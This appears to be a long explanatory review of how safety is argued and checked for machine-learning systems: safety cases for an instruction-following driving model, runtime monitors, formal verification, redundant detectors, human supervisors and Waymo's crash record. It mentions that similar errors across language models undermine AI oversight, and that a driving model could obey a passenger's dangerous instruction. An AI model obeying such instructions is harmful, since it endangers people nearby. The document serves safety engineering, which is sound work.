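SimLingo is a driving system that runs in CARLA, a driving simulator. Its vision-language-action model takes in camera images and instructions in ordinary language, and outputs driving actions with a verbal explanation. Taking instructions creates a hazard that other driverless cars do not have, since a passenger might tell the car to reverse while somebody is standing behind it.

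Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, extended the car industry's usual hazard analysis to cover instructions given to the car. They listed nine situations, such as overtaking, changing lanes and reversing, and examined what a dangerous instruction could lead to in each. The usual analysis covers only hazards, so they added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the instruction is harmless. They used the results in two argument patterns, one for the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for the claim that it accepts suitable ones.

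Whether an instruction is dangerous depends on the scene, so the evidence must pair instructions with scenes. For example, "Turn left" is harmless at an empty junction but may be fatal when a lorry is approaching. To claim with 95% confidence that the car wrongly obeys fewer than one in 100 dangerous instructions in each of the nine situations, a team would need 2,691 trials in total without a failure. Those trials would also have to reflect the many ways passengers phrase instructions.

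Yu and colleagues argue that the car should follow safe instructions so that it reaches its destination without too many penalty points. This argument partly reflects how the simulator scores a drive. A car on a public road would need a different justification, for example that a passenger might feel ill and ask it to pull over.

A more general weakness is that the published procedure does not cover what to do when there is no good evidence for a claim. In its last steps, the safety case's author goes through the lowest claims in the argument, looks in the system's documents for a "suitable solution" to each ("solution" is GSN's word for evidence) and attaches it. Yu and colleagues do expect the claims to help people identify remaining safety deficits. But paper safety could still result if a company under time pressure followed the procedure and produced a complete diagram for an unsafe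 car.

### Updating confidence during operation

A safety case reflects what its authors knew when they finished it. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) propose adjusting the confidence in a safety case's claims while the system is running. They demonstrate this in simulation with a detector for traffic cones at roadworks.

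Each claim has three numbers that add up to 1: belief that it is true, disbelief, and uncertainty. For r successes and s failures, they are

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

In tests before release, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. These counts give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. Herd and colleagues then increase the uncertainty by hand because they do not fully know how good the test data are.

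While the car drives, a monitor checks ten frames at a time. A frame counts as a failure if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Ten frames without a failure give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. One failure among the ten lowers the belief to 0.75 and raises the disbelief to 0.08. The method merges these values with the existing ones. If there were failures, it also moves part of the belief to disbelief as a penalty.

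The penalty departs from ordinary Bayesian statistics, which would treat a miss as one more count. After 2,440 cones, one more miss would then lower the estimated detection rate by only 0.04 percentage points. Herd and colleagues want a failure to lower belief sharply because it may mean that the claim is no longer true. In their simulation, the detector missed several cones, probably because other cones partly hid them. Belief fell and then recovered slowly.

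This makes the number useful as an alarm but not as an estimate of the failure rate, so a company cannot compare it with a SIL target. The counting rules also overstate the detector's performance, because a frame counts as a success even if the detector misses four cones out of ten or the frame contains no cones. A long drive on a road without cones would therefore increase confidence in the cone detector. For the drill floor, the monitor should count only frames with a person in the zone.

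It could do so only if something other than the detector showed that a person was there. The simulator has the position of every cone, but a real car does not, and a real rig does not have the position of every worker. A contractor could get this information from electronic tags or from people reviewing recordings. Herd and colleagues state that their method depends heavily on accurate operational data and well-chosen thresholds. They also assume that successive groups of frames are independent, although these may show the same cones in the same light. They plan to relax this assumption.

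### How much research deals with safety

All these methods are young. Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, suspected that researchers were building machine learning into safety-critical systems without examining closely enough whether this was safe. They searched selected conferences and journals from 2015 to 2020 and found 140 relevant papers. Of these, 38 used machine learning in the design of such systems and 36 studied the safety of systems that contained it. Another 74 used it as a tool for safety analysis, for example to find patterns in accident records. (A few papers belong to more than one group.)

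The first two numbers are almost equal, which did not support the suspicion. Askarpour and colleagues thought the result "too good to be true" and also looked at two transport conferences, where many papers on machine learning might not mention safety. At one they found no papers on the safety of learned components in six years, and at the other only a couple. They chose these conferences after the first search failed to show a gap, so the finding may not apply outside transport. Papers on the safety of learned components also became more common in 2020.

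There is more research now, but little of it takes place under real conditions. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of practical mechanisms such as monitoring, audit logs and records of where data came from. Many of the studies propose a design or a prototype, and fewer evaluate one in a realistic production setting or over a long period. Selecting the studies involved a good deal of judgement. Two reviewers read the full papers, and their agreement on which to include was 0.28, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

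### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases for general-purpose models in their safety frameworks, and researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute have written templates for them. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain that the conventional argument fits these models badly because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, often have no agreed correct answers to test against, and may build on another company's model that changes without notice. Feakins and colleagues think the laboratories have borrowed the name without much of the practice. They say the typical argument starts when the model is finished and claims that it is safe to release because tests found no dangerous behaviour. Aircraft makers also test their engines, for example against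 bird strikes, but their safety argument depends on design decisions made throughout development. Feakins and colleagues also object to the suggestion that arguments about a developer's safety culture matter only for less capable systems, because they think a careful organisation is even more necessary when a model is more capable and opaque.

### Is AMLAS an established method?

Paterson and colleagues make a reasonable case for AMLAS. They argue that earlier work either offered structures for the argument without linking them to what developers do, or covered only part of the process, such as data or testing. AMLAS covers everything from the first requirement to deployment, in any industry. It also requires teams to trace each measured score back to a hazard, which machine learning developers often neglect. Paterson and colleagues point out that when ordinary software spread quickly into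 safety-critical systems, engineers also turned to safety cases before there was an established practice.

Papers on these methods cite the long use of safety cases in aviation, rail, defence and nuclear power as a success. This long use shows that regulators and companies find safety cases useful, but it does not show that safety cases prevent accidents, because these industries also introduced better designs, inspections and training.

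A risk manager who hears that a method is "established" can apply four tests.

| Test | AMLAS |
|---|---|
| Regulators accept it | In part: it has supported guidance for the English health service, British defence and the car industry |
| Different teams reach the same verdict | Not shown: the published applications do not compare teams on the same system |
| It has a pass mark | No: each team sets and justifies its own limits |
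| Its verdicts predict what happens in service | Not shown |

On the first test, Paterson and colleagues do not report that any regulator has approved a product because of its AMLAS case, and support for official guidance is weaker than such an approval. AMLAS has no pass mark by design, because the acceptable risk has to come from the analysis of the whole system. But the open questions Paterson and colleagues list include how to define precise metrics for the safety requirements and how to justify the four data properties from a safety perspective. A team can therefore complete all six stages and still have to defend its most important numbers without help from the method.

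The fourth test is the hardest to meet because it would require service records from many systems with AMLAS cases, including systems whose cases looked weak. The York group is running further case studies, but expects them to provide qualitative insights into whether the method is feasible and leads to a clear safety case.

Conventional methods would not pass all four tests either. Adler and Klaes pointed out that nobody has stated how effective the measures in IEC 61508 are for ordinary software. However, regulators accept IEC 61508 and it has been in use for decades, whereas AMLAS is five years old. A contractor can still use AMLAS to organise the work and find gaps, as long as it does not present the completed patterns as proof that the detector is safe.

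The second test would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could give five teams the same person detector, images and description of a drill floor, and ask each for an AMLAS safety case and a verdict. They could also plant a few faults, such as mislabelled images or a test set without rain, and count how many each team found. If three teams approved the detector and two rejected it, a contractor would know that the verdict depends heavily on which team it hires.

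## Experiments on monitors, backup channels and human supervisors

A contractor that cannot show that its person detector is good enough can add a safeguard to limit the harm when the detector misses somebody. A second program can check the detector's inputs and outputs, a simpler device can take over from it, or a person can supervise it. The safety case then depends on the safeguard, so the safeguard needs its own evidence. Researchers have tested all three arrangements in controlled experiments.

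### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a separate check that runs alongside a component and triggers a safe response, such as stopping the pipe, when something leaves stated limits. The most traditional kind is a rule-based safety envelope, in which an engineer sets limits on physical quantities. One common quantity is time to collision, which is the distance to an obstacle divided by the closing speed. If the pipe is three metres from a person and approaching at one metre per second, the time to collision is three seconds, and the rule might require braking when it falls to two. A reviewer can read this rule, and a tester can try values on both sides of the limit.

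The rule works only if the measured distance to the person is reliable. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers can build such monitors when they have a second source for the measurement, but computer vision tasks often have no simple alternative to the neural network. If the network has not detected a worker, the envelope has no distance to check.

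An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector estimates how far an input departs from the training data and needs no second measurement. Dario and colleagues built a simple one that calculates four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, variation in pixel values and number of edges. They recorded the range of each property in the training images and cut off the extremes. The detector rejects a new image if any property falls outside its range. More elaborate OOD detectors compare the network's internal activations with those recorded during training. The safety case for SMIRK, the emergency-braking system, also relies on an OOD detector.

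Stopping the pipe whenever the detector's own confidence score is low would be simpler but would miss some errors, because a network can be wrong with high confidence. *TRIM* (2026) adds that when a detector misses an object completely, there may be no candidate detection to score.

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training, and the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The first monitor checked whether the aircraft was inside a defined approach cone, the second was the OOD detector, and the third checked for unusual activations inside the network. The first two columns of figures below are percentages of all images, and the last column is calculated from them.

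| Monitor | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Approach cone | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD detector | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal activations | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The pilot would still receive a wrong answer for almost 18% of the accepted images. Only the third monitor was clearly better than chance at detecting errors.

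This result makes the approach cone look slightly worse than it is. A company makes no safety claim for an aircraft outside the cone, so rejecting those images is correct even when the network finds the runway. The network was also small, and the test counted a detection as correct only if its box fitted the runway closely.

The OOD detector did much better when Dario and colleagues degraded the images. Under heavy noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor rejected every image. But under a medium blur, like that of frosted glass, the network was wrong on 39% and the monitor caught fewer than one in six of these errors. A greasy camera lens on a rig might produce a similar blur. Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors reject too many correct outputs for use in a safety-critical system.

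In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) studied the detection of people, a task closer to the drill floor. Their person detector found 64.3% of the people in a set of 2,693 photographs. They then let several monitors reject photographs, with thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate, and measured the share of people the person detector found in the rest. With three standard OOD detectors as monitors, that share rose only to between 65.1% and 65.5%. The person detector evidently misses many people in ordinary-looking photographs, for example because somebody is half hidden, and an OOD detector is not designed to reject such photographs.

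The paper's own monitor learns from the detector's mistakes. It is trained on images labelled by whether the detector missed anybody, and it compares the detector's activations with the output of a general-purpose vision network for the same image. This raised the share of people found to 84.5%. On unfamiliar kinds of images, such as cartoons, paintings and photographs taken in bad weather, the average rose only from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for unfamiliar images as well, which its own results contradict. Photographs of crowds are harder than a single worker in a fixed zone, so these percentages do not apply to a rig. But given the gap between the two kinds of monitor, a contractor would do better to train a monitor on its own detector's misses than to buy one that looks for unusual images.

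*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports much better results for a monitor that applies rules to properties of a driving system's detections, such as their confidence and their consistency over time. In 31 of 100 difficult scenarios, the network failed its safety requirement without any warning, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one, the network lost a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row because of glare. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios.

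Because the samples are small, the monitor could still, at 95% confidence, miss up to 19% of such failures and raise a false alarm in up to 3% of normal scenarios. The normal scenarios reflected ordinary driving, so they did not test how the monitor reacts to strange but harmless scenes. A consistency rule also works best when the network has recognised the person at some point. If the network never recognises a crouching worker, there is no earlier detection for the rule to compare against.

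False alarms affect safety as well as production. On the drill floor, each one stops the pipe, and if the pipe keeps stopping for no visible reason, the crew will look for a way to switch off the monitor.

### What formal verification can prove

Unlike a monitor, which reacts to a bad input after it arrives, formal verification is meant to prove in advance that a network behaves correctly for every input in a stated set. The tools usually calculate bounds on the network's output for the whole set. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the tools split the set into smaller pieces and recalculate. The result is a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer.

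*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the results of an annual competition in which teams compare their verification tools. The best tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the specified property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The largest network had 138 million parameters, so size alone no longer rules out a proof.

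The value of these proofs depends on the property being proved. One set of problems concerns small networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The networks have five inputs, including the other aircraft's distance and direction, so an engineer can state a real safety requirement, such as never reporting "clear of conflict" while an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A proof covers every combination of distance, angle and speed in the stated range, which testing cannot do.

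Engineers cannot express the property "the detector finds every worker" for a camera, because they have no specification of a person in pixel values. They usually prove robustness around a single image. In the competition's object-detection problems, the task is to determine whether a simplified network still finds a given object after any small change to the pixels of a 52 by 52 pixel image. Another set of problems covers camera movements, but only by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which is much less than a camera moves on a vibrating rig.

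Engineers can partly get around this by training a second network, a generator, to produce camera images from a few meaningful numbers. In one set of problems, one number sets the distance to a car and four others describe the surroundings, and another network must estimate the distance from the image. The tools then search for a proof over ranges of those five numbers instead of thousands of pixels. But the proof applies only to images that the generator can produce. If the generator can't draw rain properly, the proof doesn't cover rain, so the team must still argue that the artificial images resemble real ones.

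Networks that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. Researchers trained one of the competition's networks for provable robustness and tested it on small photographs in ten classes. It classified 83.5% of the photographs correctly, but the tool could guarantee the answer under tiny pixel changes for only 66.0%. For another 6.6%, the tool found neither a proof nor a counterexample within 1,000 seconds.

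The tools can be wrong. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample, and the winner gave one. The runner-up's developers "vibe-coded" it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that another program can check, which would matter a good deal to an assessor. Until then, anyone who cites a proof in a safety case should also explain why the tool can be trusted.

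### Backup channels

If the learned component steers the pipe instead of detecting people, engineers can use an arrangement called Simplex, which Sha (2001) describes in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A complex controller normally runs the machine while a simple, verified controller stands by. At every step, a small program checks whether the simple controller could still bring the machine to safety from its next position. If not, the simple controller takes over immediately.

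For example, suppose the pipe moves towards a fence at one metre per second. The brakes take 0.1 seconds to engage and then slow the pipe by two metres per second every second. The pipe travels 0.1 metres before braking and 0.25 metres while braking, so the simple controller must take over at least 0.35 metres from the fence. This calculation does not depend on how the learned controller works. Even if the learned controller output random numbers, the pipe would stop in time, provided that the position sensor, the switch and the brakes work.

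Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, recommend the same arrangement for machine learning in general. The safety argument should rest mainly on a final channel that is simple enough to verify, and everything before it should be good enough that this channel rarely has to act. Such a channel is the strongest of the safeguards here when the hazard is a fence, because a sensor on the machine can measure the distance to it. It does not help with a worker who carries no tag, unless the contractor can fit a light curtain or a pressure mat. In that case, the contractor might not need the camera.

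The remaining option is a second detector. Multiplying the two detectors' miss rates is valid only if their misses are independent. In that case, two detectors that each miss one person in 100 would both miss the same person once in 10,000 entries.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this kind of multiplication in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a missile-defence problem, without cooperating. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight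 programs failed.

The programmers made different mistakes, but often in the same difficult parts of the problem. The experiment used only one problem and student programmers, so the factor of ten may not hold in other settings. But it shows that using separate teams is not enough to make failures independent.

Learned detectors can also fail together because their developers often train them on the same public images. Suppose, for illustration, that people enter the zone 10,000 times, including 200 times at night in rain gear. Each detector misses 80 of those 200 entries and 20 of the other 9,800, or one in 100 overall. Even if the two detectors err independently within each group, they will both miss about 32 of the 200 entries in rain gear (40% of 40%). If their errors were independent across all entries, we would expect them both to miss only one.

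The general formula for two detectors with the same miss rate p is

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for none to 1 for identical misses. For p = 1 in 100, the formula gives:

| Correlation (ρ) | Both detectors miss the same person |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 920 |
| 0.3 | about 1 in 330 |
| 0.7 | about 1 in 140 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |

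The example with rain gear corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. Many statisticians would not call that strong, but it makes the joint miss rate about 30 times as high as the product of the individual miss rates. Even a correlation of 0.1 removes most of the benefit calculated by multiplying them.

Researchers have begun to measure this correlation. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), of the insurer Munich Re and its subsidiary Hartford Steam Boiler, trained several kinds of model on the same 2,000 small photographs and compared their errors on 500 others. Two convolutional networks, commonly used for images, often erred on the same photographs, but their errors correlated only weakly with those of quite different methods, such as random forests. This suggests that a contractor gains more from adding a different kind of model than from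 buying the same kind from a second supplier. However, the test was small, and Li and colleagues did not try to make the models accurate. More accurate detectors make fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be on hard cases that every detector gets wrong.

Studies of language models suggest that separate models can make the same errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. Buying models from different companies does not guarantee that their errors will be independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would explain. The size of the effect should not be assumed to be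 the same for person detectors on a drill floor, but the likely causes, such as shared training data and similar designs, also exist in computer vision.

Voting between models still helps. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which a majority vote among three programs written by AI agents cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining models gave less than half the reliability gain expected if their failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) uses the share of the expected gain that is achieved to measure how well redundancy works. A similar calculation for the rain-gear example gives 69%, because the second detector reduces the misses from 100 to 32, when independent failures would have left only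 one. Even so, a safety case that assumed independence would underestimate the misses by a factor of 32.

Combining the detectors differently would not catch the 32 people. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) points out that no voting rule can correct an error that all the detectors share. Stopping the pipe when either detector detects a person misses the fewest people, but it also combines the false alarms of both.

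A contractor should therefore test the two channels together. To claim with 95% confidence that both miss the same entry less than once in 10,000 entries, it needs about 30,000 staged entries without such a miss. If that is too many, the contractor can look for a second channel that fails for different physical reasons. A thermal camera, for example, does not need daylight, but thick rain gear may hide body heat from it. The team should stage extra entries in conditions that might defeat both sensors.

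### Human supervisors

Many companies name a person as the last safeguard. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this role is difficult. Designers automate a task because they think operators are unreliable, but leave operators the parts they could not work out how to automate. Operators must also check the work of a machine that was installed because it does the job better than they do. Those who rarely run the process by hand lose practice, yet they have to take over when something unusual is happening. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice.

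Bainbridge drew on research in process control, and her essay contains no experiment of its own. Later researchers have tested most of its parts.

**Vigilance.** In the best-known experiment, *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter afterwards. Even when people are fresh, they miss rare targets more often than common ones. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered pictures for an object. They missed it 7% of the time when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did.

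A driller supervising a good detector is looking for even rarer events. If the detector misses one person in 1,000 and the driller overlooks 30% of those people, together they miss about one person in 3,300. This improvement, a factor of about 3.3, is less than the factor of ten between one SIL and the next. The calculation also assumes that the people the detector misses are no harder for the driller to spot than other people, although darkness and rain gear affect both the detector and the driller.

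**Takeover time.** The driller also has to act in time. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency, which took them between about 2 and 26 seconds. People react faster in an emergency, and pressing a stop button is simpler than steering a car. But the light curtain's distance calculation allowed half a second in total, and a walking person covers 3.2 metres in two seconds.

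*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), an analysis of 129 studies, found that drivers took longer to take over when they held a phone or other device. They were faster when the car alerted them with sound or vibration and when they had already practised a takeover. These findings apply only when the car warns the driver, and it gives no warning if its detector misses a person. Schneider and colleagues also note that many people doubt whether cars can look far enough ahead to give drivers enough warning.

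Human supervisors can fail to intervene even when they are watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. Near the end, the car failed to avoid an object in its path. Twenty-one drivers hit the object even though they were looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to react. A safety operator in a test vehicle, like the one in Tempe in 2018, has the same job for hours at a time.

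People tend to follow a system's advice even when it is wrong, which is known as **automation bias**. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of certain events. Students whose aid failed to report those events responded correctly to only 59% of them, although they had the same instruments.

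Experts can also show automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on the standard scale of suspicion. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each X-ray and presented it as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
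|---|---|---|
| Least experienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Most experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion. The experiment compares good suggestions with bad ones, so it does not show how the same radiologists would have done without suggestions. Also, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, a far higher error rate than a hospital would tolerate. A better system would give fewer bad suggestions, but radiologists might then have less reason to be suspicious of those that remain.

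Training in the use of AI does not remove the effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors advice from a chatbot on six cases. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. These doctors scored an average of 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those whose advice contained no errors.

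**Loss of skill.** The most direct recent evidence for Bainbridge's worry that people lose skills they don't practise comes from colonoscopy, where doctors search the bowel for growths that may become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

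This was an observational study without random assignment of patients, and it had no comparison group of doctors who had never used the AI. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill. The study does not prove that the AI caused the decline, but it is a good reason to monitor skills after automation.

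Randomised trials show that AI can also help people find more while they are using it. In a trial with 685 patients (Repici, Badalamenti and colleagues, 2020, *Efficacy of Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia in a Randomized Trial*), doctors found growths in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and in 40.4% when they did not. If this result and the Polish one are both right, a hospital benefits while the AI is working, but when it breaks down the hospital is worse off than before it introduced the AI.

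The Swedish MASAI trial assigned more than 105,000 women either to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray, or to screening with AI. The AI estimated each woman's risk, and two radiologists read the high-risk X-rays while one read the rest. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, with 44% less reading work in the AI group. Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted cancers that came to light between screenings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study* (Gommers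 and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that the AI caused radiologists to miss many more cancers.

Two differences may explain why MASAI seems to contradict Dratsch and colleagues. In MASAI, a radiologist still examined every X-ray, and the AI mostly decided how much human attention each one received. Its suggestions were also much better than those in the experiment. A driller who watches a screen in case the detector fails is more like the drivers on the test track. The contractor could give the driller a more active role, for example by requiring the driller to look at the zone and press a button before each pipe movement, with the detector as a second check. This would slow the work, and pressing the button could become a habit, but it would not rely on someone noticing a rare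 failure while nothing else is happening.

Practice with failures also helps. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained people to run a simulated life-support system with an automated aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more carefully than those who had only received a warning, but some of them still followed a wrong diagnosis.

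Airport X-ray machines test screeners at work by inserting pictures of fake weapons into real luggage scans and recording whether the screener notices. While the pipe is locked, a contractor could test the driller similarly by occasionally playing a recording in which a person enters the zone and the detector stays silent. If the crew notices 29 of these planted failures in a row, which takes about a month at one a day, the contractor can claim with 95% confidence that they overlook fewer than one in ten. But planting failures makes them more common, and people are better at finding common targets, so the claim holds only while the contractor keeps planting them.

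## Accident rates of automated systems in service

Experiments on monitors, backups and supervisors show how systems fail, but not whether a system reduces injuries in everyday use. Researchers can find that out only with a count of accidents, a measure of exposure such as miles driven, and a comparison group that did the same job without the system. Nobody assigns trips or factories to the two groups at random, so the groups usually differ in other ways.

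Driverless taxis have some of the best accident data of any systems that depend on learned components, and most of the useful data comes from one company.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs taxis without a driver in several American cities. According to Waymo's safety pages, these taxis had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. This is the 82% reduction that the press reported in September 2026. The taxis had about 183 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance. Three crashes seriously injured or killed somebody, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. All these figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

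Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers. In 2024, Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The advantage has hardly changed since then, although the fleet is now much larger. Their 2025 paper covers 56.7 million miles and splits the crashes into 11 types. According to Waymo's summary, there were 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer with pedestrians.

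The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports that operators of driverless cars had to file with the federal road safety regulator from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 22% of the incidents to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, or about 1.3 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had about 900,000 in 222 billion miles, or about 4.1 per million.

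| Evidence | Outcome | Waymo compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Any injury | 82% fewer | about 79% to 85% |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Serious injury or death | 95% fewer | about 85% to 99% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Any crash worth reporting to the police | 68% fewer | 60% to 75% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Non-fatal injury | 81% fewer | 68% to 89% |

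The intervals for Waymo's figures are calculated from its crash counts and treat the human rate as exact, so they account for chance variation in those counts but not for a badly chosen human comparison. Teoh and colleagues had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, and their paper has not yet been peer reviewed. Their judgement of whether each crash was reportable is subjective, although the police were involved in 68% of the crashes they considered reportable and only 16% of the others.

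According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some critics object that comparing new cars full of sensors with an average fleet mainly shows that automatic braking works. A study of insurance claims by the insurer Swiss Re, with Waymo, addresses this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than the overall driving population, and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars with modern driver assistance. The age of the human drivers' cars therefore explains little of the difference.

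### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo's researchers calculate a comparison rate from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where the taxis operate, excluding freeways. They divide the number of vehicles in crashes, rather than the number of crashes, by the miles driven. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so the two methods give very different rates. In 2022 the country had 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a taxi fleet with the lower number would make it look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

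The researchers raise the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that the regulator estimates are never reported to the police. They also give more weight to the districts where the taxis drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes.

The first adjustment has a fairly small effect. Without it, the benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage falls from 82% to 74%. The choice of area can matter much more. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71, while Teoh and colleagues, who used the whole urban area and did not correct for unreported crashes, found 1.27. With their figures, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes in the city is 76% instead of 90%, and its reduction in all police-reportable crashes is only 35%. In Austin, they found Waymo's rate to be 3% higher than the human rate, but this is based on two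 crashes.

Under-reporting can also make driverless cars look worse than they are. For most of this period, their operators had to report any physical contact. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile an hour. Infobae's figure of 797 Waymo crashes in six months therefore cannot be compared with police statistics.

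A risk manager can conclude that Waymo's taxis have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, but the exact percentage difference is much less certain.

### Slow streets, empty cars and new software

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collects objections from several academics. Henry Liu, who runs a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, notes that the taxis have mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. The benchmark excludes freeways, but that may not be enough to correct for this difference. Teoh and colleagues found that 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Nobody has the mileage data by speed limit needed to determine how much of the benefit comes from slow streets.

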